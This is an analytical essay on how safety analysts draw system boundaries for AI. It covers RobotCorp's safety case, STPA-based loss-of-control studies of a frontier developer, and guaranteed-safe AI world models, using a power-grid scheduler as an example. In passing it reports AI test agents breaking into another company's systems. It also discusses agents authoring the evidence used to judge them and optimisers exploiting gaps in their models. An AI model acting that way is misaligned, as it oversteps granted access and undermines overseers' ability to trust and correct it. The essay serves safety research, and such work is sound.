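The RobotCorp team first tried to reuse Google DeepMind's safety case for the model. Google had argued that scheming couldn't lead to severe harm when the company used the model internally. This argument depended on Google's oversight, which a customer doesn't get with the model. The threshold for severe harm was also too high for RobotCorp. Barrett and colleagues take it to be more than $1 billion, so Google's case wouldn't rule out a $500 million loss, which is 50 times RobotCorp's limit. Some objections to Google's case were also unresolved.

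They recommend that AI developers supply safety cases for models as components that state the conditions under which each claim holds. Suppliers already do this for a safety element out of context under ISO 26262.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general gap, the limited practical guidance on drawing boundaries for composite systems, including those that combine parts from several vendors. Existing standards suggest that an organisation determine its role, such as developer, provider or customer, but one company can have several of these roles, and others may modify its model and reuse it in a different industry. There is also no standard way to list what a composite system depends on or who is responsible for each interface. The paper leaves this as an open problem for regulators, developers, supply-chain experts and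 standards bodies.

Interface matrices and development interface agreements look like a reasonable start, but two companies negotiate such an agreement, and a model may have millions of users. Published conditions of use would be more practical, though each customer would still have to check that it meets them.

### The developer's organisation as the system

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) draws the boundary around the developer's whole organisation. It analyses a generic company that develops frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and whose own engineers use an AI coding agent. The paper reconstructs the company's controls from public documents and simplifying assumptions. The company's engineers, safety staff, agent, code and infrastructure are inside the boundary. Customers, other companies,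 regulators and the public are outside.

They say the boundary can generally be taken as whatever the stakeholders have some control over. The STPA handbook refers to the designers' control instead, and the difference matters here. Carlucci and colleagues take the stakeholders to be the developer and its executives, which gives them both the boundary and the list of losses:

- intellectual property or proprietary information
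- the integrity of the company's ethical standards or safety policies
- reputation
- revenue or shareholder value
- regulatory compliance or legal standing
- human agency or control over internal infrastructure or code

The analysis concentrates on the first and last of these. Death, injury and damage to other people's property aren't on the list.

RobotCorp's safety case makes almost the opposite choice. It counts deaths and casualties, and it acknowledges putting little emphasis on the disclosure of commercial secrets. Both analyses examine an AI coding agent inside a company, but they would give an engineer very different ideas of what could go wrong.

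The outer boundary stays the same throughout the paper by Carlucci and colleagues, but the limit of resolution changes with the method. Their STPA diagram has three controllers: a safety and security function, a software engineer and the AI agent. The company's code is the main controlled process. They also use Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, which looks for gaps in a written description of how a system is meant to operate. The model they built for it has 15 controllers, including an executive responsible for safety. Executives' losses define the analysis, but the STPA diagram has no separate box for executives, so it is less suited to examining their decisions.

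The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, describes work as a set of activities that depend on one another. The model here has six. Two of them, providing computing infrastructure and setting company policy, mark the edge of the model because the authors assume they stay stable during a single coding task. That assumption is reasonable for a task that takes an afternoon. Policies change over several months, and the authors allow for this when they consider longer periods.

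They decided against fault trees and FMEA, mainly because they see both as methods for tracing the failure of individual parts. This slightly understates fault trees, which can include a component that works properly at the wrong moment, as the drawbridge did. Their stronger objection to fault trees is that people may lose control of an AI system gradually, without any clear triggering event.

A language model generated about 250 loss scenarios for the STPA, and a second instance of the model grouped them into roughly 30 types. The authors say the scenarios were independently verified, but warn that the model's help may have skewed which ones they considered and that the list isn't complete.

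They also say that other analysts could plausibly draw different boundaries, choose different losses and find different hazards from the same sources, and they present their work as "one defensible application of each method". The experiments on agreement between analysts support this caution. They think the methods let others check such judgements, and they give a reason readers can test for leaving out societal losses.

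### Whether societal losses would blur the boundary

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that the developer's perspective "appears to understate the stakes". They treat society as a higher-level stakeholder with its own system, which the developer's outputs affect. If a model is stolen, for example, the developer loses intellectual property, but society could face uncontrolled proliferation. Carlucci and colleagues argue that combining the two levels would blur the system boundary and make the analysis "too diffuse to generate actionable requirements". They therefore exclude loss of life and loss of human control over critical infrastructure or the whole planet from their analysis, though they mention links to societal risk where relevant.

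This is a good reason to keep society outside the system boundary, but a weak one for leaving harm to society off the list of losses. The nuclear plant's designers count deaths in the city without putting the city inside their boundary. The analysis could similarly have listed "death or serious injury of people outside the company" as a seventh loss and kept the same boundary.

One of their hazards is that the AI system has more permissions than its task requires. This could lead to the new loss as well as the old ones, and the constraint would still be to restrict permissions to the minimum, which is just as specific as before. RobotCorp's case also counts harm to its customers' employees, without making its proposed controls vague.

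The additional loss might also reveal new hazards. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. Barrett and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that an AI system's interactions with its environment could become "potentially unbounded". An analyst using the list of six losses could record the damage to OpenAI's reputation and legal standing, but not the damage to Hugging Face.

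An agent that needs internet access for its task could enter another organisation's computers without having excessive permissions, so the hazard about permissions wouldn't cover this case. An analyst who counted harm to outsiders could add the hazard "the agent has access to another organisation's computers without that organisation's consent". The developer could act on the resulting constraint because it controls the agent's network connections.

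One defence is that the developer's losses already stand in for society's, because all eight hazards in the paper are linked to loss of reputation and a company that seriously harmed the public would probably suffer for it. This holds only if people discover the harm and trace it to the company. The company's loss may also be much smaller than the public's, which would matter if the company used its own losses to decide which hazards to fix first. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately don't rank their hazards, so their results avoid this problem.

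Leaving out societal losses is also hard to reconcile with their definition of loss of control. By that definition, people have lost control if they can no longer reliably stop or reverse an AI system's changes in time to prevent "serious organisational or societal harms". How quickly they must act therefore depends on which harms count. Reversing a change within a day might be soon enough to protect the company's revenue but far too late to protect a hospital that uses its software.

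California's SB 53 may already have settled part of the question. According to Carlucci and colleagues, it requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. Leveson holds designers responsible for safety requirements passed down from the larger system, and this looks like such a requirement. The list of six losses covers it only as a matter of compliance, so an analyst could check that the company had filed its assessment without considering whether anyone would be hurt.

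The authors' reason is more convincing for losses that no single developer can foresee. If ten companies let AI agents maintain the same shared software, a serious failure might depend on what all ten had done. Adding a loss to one company's list wouldn't reveal this. Somebody would have to analyse the companies together and have enough authority to make them act on the results.

### How much of the life cycle

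A safety case also has a boundary in time. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises safety cases for frontier AI because most of them focus on the decision to deploy a model. In other industries, a safety case covers a system from early development until it is taken out of service. An aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and the bird-strike test is only one part of the argument. A case that starts at deployment can include tests that found nothing wrong, but it leaves out earlier choices, such as how to train the model, that could have removed a hazard.

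They also object to writing a separate safety case for each stage of training, because the stages affect one another. The objection is slightly overstated, since carmakers and their suppliers already divide analyses in a similar way, but it does apply if nobody checks what each case assumes about the others.

The main claim in RobotCorp's safety case covers three months but includes harm over the lifetime of the products that the agent helped to make. The most sensible reading is that the claim covers code the agent writes during those three months, and that an injury the code causes five years later still counts. The wording doesn't make this clear, and a narrower reading would leave out most of the harm that the code could do.

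The earlier *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapted STPA into a guideline for AI called PHASE. PHASE covers both the development and operation of an AI system, so an analyst can examine how the company built the system as well as what the system does in use.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses STPA to classify the causes of loss of control and tries the approach on a very simple control system archetype. An analyst can use an archetype to see which kinds of cause to look for, but anyone applying it to a real product still has to decide which people and companies belong inside the boundary.

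### Control and observation at four levels

These analyses suggest four possible levels for the boundary. The table compares what people at each level can usually change and observe.

| Boundary | What they can change | What they can observe | What they can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Architecture and training | Outputs during tests | Harm that depends on tools, users or surroundings |
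| Product | Permissions, checks on outputs, physical safeguards | How the product behaves in its own setting | Flaws inside a supplied model |
| Organisation | Staff roles, access, policies, decisions to deploy | Internal records, incidents, reports from staff | Harm to outsiders, if only the company's losses count |
| Society | Laws, liability, emergency planning | Published documents, required reports, patterns across companies | Causes inside a company that nobody discloses |

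A wider boundary offers more ways to prevent a loss, but the people who can make a change may not see that it is needed. RobotCorp could see a robot moving oddly in a customer's factory, but it would need Google DeepMind to retrain the model, and Google DeepMind wouldn't see the robot. A regulator could require both companies to report such events, but it would depend on what they reported.

Carlucci and colleagues put the boundary around the developer but worked from outside it, so they could see only what developers had published. They say that someone inside a company could get sharper results by following the same procedures with its internal data. However, employees might find it harder to name a loss that would embarrass their employer.

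AI agents also make observation harder because they can write some of the evidence about themselves. A coding agent may produce the tests, comments and change records that engineers later use to judge its work. In the RobotCorp case, Barrett and colleagues give this material no weight unless someone has independently established the same point, and they plan a register that lists the check for each item.

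## Applying boundary guidance to an AI world model

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for proving that an AI system will stay within agreed limits, instead of relying on tests alone. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testers can always miss a serious failure. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release.

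Their alternative has three parts. The world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, the safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and the verifier uses the world model to check whether the AI meets the specification. Nobody has to understand how the AI arrived at an output, as long as the output must pass this check before it takes effect.

Like a hazard analysis, a proof can be free of errors and still not cover a cause that the modeller left out.

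### What a proof covers

Let $W$ be the set of all the ways in which, according to the model, the world might behave. In simplified notation, which isn't the paper's, the verifier shows that

$$P_w(\text{the AI violates the specification})\le\delta\quad\text{for every }w\text{ in }W,$$

where $\delta$ is the highest acceptable probability. The bound applies to the real world only if the real world behaves in one of the ways in $W$. If it doesn't, the mathematics is still correct, but it no longer tells us whether the AI is safe.

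A vague model can therefore be good enough. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people as a set of possible behaviours. The verifier must then check every behaviour in the set, but no one needs to estimate how likely each one is.

They don't ask for a complete model of the world, since how much detail the model needs depends on the specification and on where the AI will work. But by their definition, the model must cover all potential future effects that are relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much. This standard is demanding, and it includes no method for finding the relevant effects. Engineers' guidance on boundaries might help modellers find them.

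### Safeguarded AI in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this approach through a £59 million programme, which it describes on its page *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA originally wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks from other AI agents. Dalrymple, who first led the programme, is now its technical adviser, and Nora Ammann is its director.

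The programme has since changed course. In its new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that AI has advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme and moved its £18 million to tools for modelling and verification. It also dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment, and now puts cybersecurity first. Projects from the first phase will run to their scheduled end, and the programme is due to finish in late 2027.

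Energy grid balancing is still among the uses ARIA names. Ammann warns that proving directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be intractable. She suggests training an AI to find a certificate, a mathematical object that implies the grid is stable and that a small, trusted program can check. This makes the proof easier to find, but the world model covers no more than it did before. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people need to audit these most carefully.

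### An AI that schedules an electricity grid

In this illustration, which uses made-up figures, an AI plans a power grid's operation for the next day. Every half hour, the AI proposes which power stations should run, how much each should produce and when batteries should charge. A verifier checks each plan before any instruction goes out. The losses are blackouts, damaged equipment and injuries to workers.

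The modeller has to draw two lines. The system boundary separates the grid company's equipment, software and staff from their environment. The edge of the world model separates what the model includes from what it leaves out. The weather, for example, is outside the system boundary but should be inside the model.

SureshKumar and Kannan (2026), in *A Formal Theory on Problem Space as a Semantic World Model*, define both lines formally. By "world model" they mean a description of a problem that engineers write before they choose a solution. They don't mean a model for proving an AI safe, but their definition of a boundary is still useful here. It is a partition, so everything in the model belongs to exactly one side. At the system boundary, the partition is

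$$U=S\;\cup\;(X\cup V),$$

where $U$ is everything in the model, $S$ is the system, $X$ is the external systems and $V$ is the environment. These three sets have no members in common.

External systems can affect the system and receive something from it, while the environment, in the paper's narrower sense, only acts on other things. The definition of an outbound interaction covers flows from the system to external systems but not to the environment. The paper isn't quite consistent about this, because it also claims that its categories cover every interaction, and a later definition allows flows to the environment.

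A modeller can avoid the problem by treating anything the AI can affect as an external system. For the grid, that gives the following model:

| Part of the world | Where it belongs | What the model allows |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Environment | Any wind, cloud and temperature within the forecast's limits |
| Control-room operators | System | Any action that their controls permit |
| Electricity market | External system | Any offers that the market's rules permit, including reactions to the AI's plans |
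| The AI's messages to people | Outputs of the AI | Only alerts from a fixed list |

The operators are inside the system because the company trains them and designs their controls. The market is an external system because the AI's plans can influence it. If a plan leaves little spare capacity, the owner of a power station might hold back supply to raise the price. The weather belongs to the environment when the plan covers one day. But a plan that burned more coal over several decades could affect the climate, so the modeller could no longer treat the weather as part of the environment.

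SureshKumar and Kannan also take it as an axiom that anything outside the model is irrelevant to the analysis. This lets them reason consistently within the model, but a safety case would need evidence that the axiom is true.

### Five rules from hazard analysis

Parts of all five rules below already appear in the work on guaranteed-safe AI. Dalrymple and colleagues also mention fault trees and cite Leveson's book, but they don't pair each idea with a particular engineering practice or apply the ideas to the grid.

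| Rule | Engineering practice | Published counterpart in guaranteed-safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| State hazards at the boundary and allow any environment | STPA | Check every behaviour in a set |
| Record assumptions | ISO 26262 | Make the model's assumptions explicit and open to audit |
| List every output channel | FMEA | Let no output take effect without the verifier's approval |
| Compare the proved bound with omitted causes | Fault trees | Allow for the probability that the model is wrong |
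| Review the boundary after changes | Fault trees | Monitor the system and limit how long it runs |

### Hazards in any environment

The modeller can base the specification on a dangerous state of the grid rather than on blackouts. One such hazard is having too little spare capacity to survive the loss of the largest power station. If demand is 30,000 megawatts (MW) and the largest station produces 1,200 MW, the plan must make at least 31,200 MW available. A plan with 31,000 MW fails the check even if every station works that day.

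As in STPA, the modeller doesn't have to predict what turns the hazard into a loss, such as when the largest station will fail or which hospitals lack backup power.

The weather is harder because it can cause the hazard. Suppose the plan includes 26,000 MW from other sources and an expected 6,000 MW of wind power, for a total of 32,000 MW, which is enough. But if the wind forecast ranges from 4,500 to 7,500 MW, the total could be as low as 30,500 MW. The verifier would reject the plan until the AI added another 700 MW.

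A wider range is safer but costs more. If the modeller allowed for no wind at all, the AI would have to find 5,200 MW, most of which would sit idle on an ordinary day. Dalrymple and colleagues put specifications that hold in every possible world at the top of their scale of rigour. The scheduler can't reach that level, because an extreme enough storm could disconnect every power station, so the modeller has to choose a limit and state it.

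### Assumptions that somebody can check

An item definition in ISO 26262 records what the item requires from the systems around it. The grid modeller can do the same, and also record how to detect a false assumption.

| Assumption | Who can confirm it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| No single event disconnects more than 1,200 MW | Network planners | Two large stations depend on the same power line |
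| Wind power stays within the forecast range | Forecasters | Measured output falls below 4,500 MW |
| Operators carry out an instruction within ten minutes or report that they can't | Control-room manager | A confirmation is late or missing |

The first assumption fails if two 800 MW stations share a line, because a single fault could then disconnect 1,600 MW and leave the grid 400 MW short. A proof based on the size of the largest station wouldn't reveal this, but a planner who read the table might notice it.

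A computer can check for some of this evidence while the grid is running. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same arrangement for a self-driving car, in which monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold and a backup system takes over if they don't. The backup should rely on weaker assumptions than the main system. Nobody can switch off a grid's scheduler, so the backup might be a simple program that keeps far more capacity in reserve. It should also use a different source of wind data, so that one faulty forecast can't cause errors in both programs.

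### Every output channel

The scheduler's most obvious outputs are its instructions to power stations, but it may also control batteries, publish expected prices, send alerts to operators, write records that engineers use to train its successor, and request data from other computers. The modeller would list these six outputs in an interface matrix against everyone and everything that could receive them. Five kinds of recipient would give 30 cells to fill in.

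For each cell, the modeller decides whether to model the effect, limit it or block the channel. Blocking is often the easiest option. For example, a scheduler that needs only one weather feed can work without general internet access, and nobody has to model the internet if the AI can't reach it. The matrix also shows which channels the proof doesn't cover. This helps the reviewer, who could otherwise easily mistake a proof about the plans for a proof about the AI.

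Alerts to operators are useful, so the modeller might limit them rather than remove them. Free text of up to 200 characters, with 30 possible symbols, allows about $10^{295}$ full-length messages. If the AI must instead choose from a list of 40 standard alerts, people can examine each one. But standard alerts can still mislead through their timing. Sending one every half hour gives about $10^{77}$ possible sequences a day. The modeller should therefore also limit how often the AI can send them.

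### The proved bound and what it leaves out

According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a proof should account for the possibility that the model is wrong. If the AI provably meets its specification for $n$ steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, the AI should meet the specification in the real world with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If the proof itself allows violations with probability $\delta$, adding the two risks gives

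$$P(\text{violation})\le\delta+1-(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

This has the same form as the fault tree bound, with errors in the model as the omitted causes.

Suppose the proof gives the scheduler a $\delta$ of one in a million per day, and the model is wrong in at most one half-hour in 100,000. A day has 48 half-hours, so errors in the model could contribute up to about $4.8\times10^{-4}$ per day. This is 480 times the proved $\delta$, so the team should improve the model rather than the proof.

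The modeller therefore has to write down a value for $\varepsilon$ and where it came from. Estimating $\varepsilon$ is much harder than finding the failure rate of a relay, because engineers can test thousands of identical relays. To claim a total risk of at most $10^{-5}$ per day, the scheduler's modeller would need $\varepsilon$ to be below about $1.9\times10^{-7}$, or one wrong half-hour in roughly 300 years. Supporting that figure with 95% confidence would take about 900 years of error-free data, treating each half-hour as independent. A hundred similar grids could supply the data in nine years, but only if neither the grids nor the AI changed in the meantime.

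For a system like this, $\varepsilon$ will probably be a judgement. Stating it is still worthwhile because it lets a reviewer see that the proved figure of one in a million isn't the risk of a violation.

### When a proof expires

A proof applies to one version of the AI, one world model and one configuration of the grid. The modeller should record all three, along with the changes that would require a new proof. These changes would include a new power station or a connection to a neighbouring country's grid.

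Changes in people's behaviour are easier to miss. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that human drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, which could invalidate earlier safety tests. Operators who carefully check the scheduler's plans in its first month may stop doing so after a year without mistakes. If the safety case relies on them to notice errors, it may no longer hold, even though the equipment and software are the same.

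The list of losses can change as well. SureshKumar and Kannan prove that a model can be sufficient for one set of desired outcomes but insufficient once somebody adds to that set. For example, a grid company can use a model that allows any legal offer in the market to show that the lights stay on whatever the traders do. If a regulator also asks the company to prevent unfairly high prices, that model won't be enough, because it can't show what customers will pay.

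Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving an AI for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or hand over to a safe mode. A shorter period makes each proof easier, but doesn't by itself reduce the risk over a whole year. With the error rate in the example, the probability that the model is right all year could be as low as 84%, whether the company uses one long proof or 365 short ones. The shorter period helps if someone compares the model with the previous day's events before renewing the approval, and corrects it if necessary.

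### An optimiser can find the gaps

The main difference between an AI and a relay is that the AI searches for ways to do better. If the causes missing from a fault tree are rare, a relay will rarely encounter them, but a scheduler that compares thousands of plans may encounter them often, because errors in its model can make a plan look best.

Suppose the modeller forgot that power lines can carry less electricity on hot days, and this makes one plan in 10,000 look cheaper than it really is. A plan chosen at random would almost certainly be fine. But if the AI compares 10,000 independent plans, the probability that at least one has the flaw is

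$$1-(1-10^{-4})^{10{,}000}\approx0.63.$$

If the flawed plans always look best, the AI will choose one 63% of the time. This can happen even if the AI intends no harm and doesn't know that the model is wrong.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the law as a problem for safety specifications, but it applies equally to world models. A value of $\varepsilon$ based on years of human scheduling may therefore be far too low for an AI, which could choose plans that no human would have tried.

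A proof over a set of possibilities offers some protection. If the real world is in $W$, the bound holds for any plan that passes the check, however hard the AI searched for it. The modeller should therefore prefer a generous range for wind power to a single forecast. The company could also restrict the AI to plans that resemble ones operators have used, or test its plans in a second simulator that it can't optimise against.

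Physical safeguards, like the pressure tank's relief valve, can help even when the model is wrong. Many grids have relays that disconnect some customers automatically if the frequency falls too far. These relays cause a small blackout to prevent a larger one, so the company can't treat them as a full substitute for an accurate model.

### Messages that persuade people

Suppose the scheduler tells an operator that a line is about to overload and recommends disconnecting a substation. If the operator follows this advice, the grid departs from the plan that the verifier checked, so a proof about the plan doesn't cover what happens next.

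Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, describes a more general version of the problem. A chatbot's reply could end up on social media, in a political speech or in an email to anyone in the world, so the modeller wouldn't know whose minds to include. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that proving a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a very detailed world model. They consider proving instead that it never gives advice it believes to be harmful, but this requires a reliable way to find out what it believes.

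In the control room, the modeller can avoid predicting what the operator will believe by allowing for every action the controls permit. The specification then has to hold even if the AI talks the operator into the worst of those actions. The company could restrict what the controls permit, for instance by requiring a second person to approve any disconnection of a substation, but this could delay an operator who needs to act quickly in an emergency.

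Messages to the public are harder to contain. If the AI advised people to charge their cars before a storm and 500,000 of them plugged in 7-kilowatt chargers at once, demand would rise by 3,500 MW, nearly three times the reserve. The modeller could bound this effect by counting chargers, but couldn't similarly count what people might come to believe or what they might do as a result. An interface matrix can include a row for "messages to the public" but can't list all their effects. The safest choice is to give the scheduler no such channel and leave public announcements to people.

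### Whether anyone can build a good enough model

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI doubt that its world models can ever support strong guarantees about the physical world. Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and uses the Perseverance rover's Mars landing as an example. Its engineers used a formal tool to check the landing software for internal errors. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even a perfect proof about the software would leave the other 80% of the risk. He adds that an accurate model also needs accurate data about the world's current state, which can be the most expensive part to obtain.

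Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee but avoids overstating it. This is reasonable if the modeller's estimate of the uncertainty is sound.

They also argue that an AI has to plan reliably to be seriously dangerous, so if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This is less convincing, because an AI planning a blackout would need to understand only one way to cause it, whereas the verifier's model has to cover every way. The AI's understanding might also be in a form that people can't read or check.

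Finally, they reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that they are true.

Ammann defends the approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, but says it isn't a full solution to the risks of AI. She argues that a model needs to be accurate but doesn't need to be exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without giving the exact temperature. The range for wind power works the same way.

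In the comments on her post, a critic addressed as Zac, presumably the Zac Hatfield-Dodds who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, calls the claim that useful models of this kind are feasible "risible". He also complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood settings when discussing feasibility, but about the dangers of near-future AI when discussing importance. The grid example supports part of this complaint. A useful range for wind power seems achievable, but we would learn little about a general-purpose chatbot by proving the scheduler safe. Another commenter asks how anyone could produce such a model of human psychology. Limiting what people's controls permit answers this only in places like a control room.

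The same critic says that monitoring an AI while it runs would be pointless if we had a guarantee. This is a better argument against the word "guaranteed" than against monitoring, because the guarantee depends on assumptions and the monitor checks whether they still hold. A commenter who works on guaranteed-safe AI sees it as one imperfect layer of protection among several, and thinks the name is misleading if others share that view.

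Both sides also discuss machines that make DNA. In his talk, Hatfield-Dodds says that predicting which sequences are harmful would require biology far beyond current science. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replies in the comments that he never proposed to predict this. Under his proposal, a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show that the machine can't make any others.

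Omohundro's reply effectively redraws the system boundary by taking human biology out of the world model and leaving it to the board. This makes the proof much easier, but the machine is only as safe as the board's list. The criticism did apply to the paper, however, because one of its examples uses a world model of how molecular structures cause disease.

Zac would like to see a demonstration project. ARIA has decided to drop the second call for cyber-physical applications, which makes a demonstration on something like a power grid less likely before the programme ends. ARIA is still supporting a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of its processes. It will also have to decide how much of the market and its people to include in the models.
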